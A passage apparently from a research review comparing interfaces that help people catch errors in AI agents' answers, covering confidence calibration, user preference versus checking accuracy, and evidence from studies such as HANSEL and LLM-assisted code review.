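The linked interface may have made confidence less informative. With the standard log, participants' confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a correct answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the linked interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. These figures rest on only 11 missed errors per interface, but they suggest that evaluators should compare confidence in right and wrong decisions instead of reporting one average.

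Preference did agree with accuracy in one case. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants ranked the requirements list highest among the three summaries (average rank 2.08), followed by citations (2.17) and the flowchart (2.75). The number of wrong answers people caught with each summary followed the same order. However, two unrelated rankings of three designs have a one-in-six chance of matching, and the average ranks of the first two were almost tied. Individual preferences also varied widely, and each summary was at least one participant's favorite and another's last choice.

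The same study shows that people may prefer one tool but trust another for checking. The full log had the worst average rank for preference (3.00) but the best (2.00) when eight participants ranked the designs by how well they would support checking. In the HANSEL study, participants rated the new interface much higher for helping them identify problems (4.00 out of 5, compared with 2.57), although they corrected only two more wrong answers with it.

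In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred a tool that gave them an AI review at the start over one that answered questions on demand, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference may work against them, because starting from an AI review narrowed developers' attention in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

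Extraction accuracy is the hardest of the four to assess. The HANSEL study measured both extraction and human performance, but it tested only one extractor, so it can't show whether people would do better with a more accurate one. An experimenter could test this by deliberately removing some of the needed pages, as the line-graph researchers did when they shifted their heatmaps.

Indirect evidence from the linked interface suggests that a tool may be very accurate at finding an agent's support for its answer and still do little to help people find errors. The interface's links were handmade, so they were probably more accurate than an automatic extractor's, but people caught no more errors with them than with the standard log. The complete code reviews were also handmade, and developers who used them reported nearly every planted issue. The tasks and participants were different, but so was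 the content. The reviews pointed to the faults themselves, while the links led to the agent's support for its answer.
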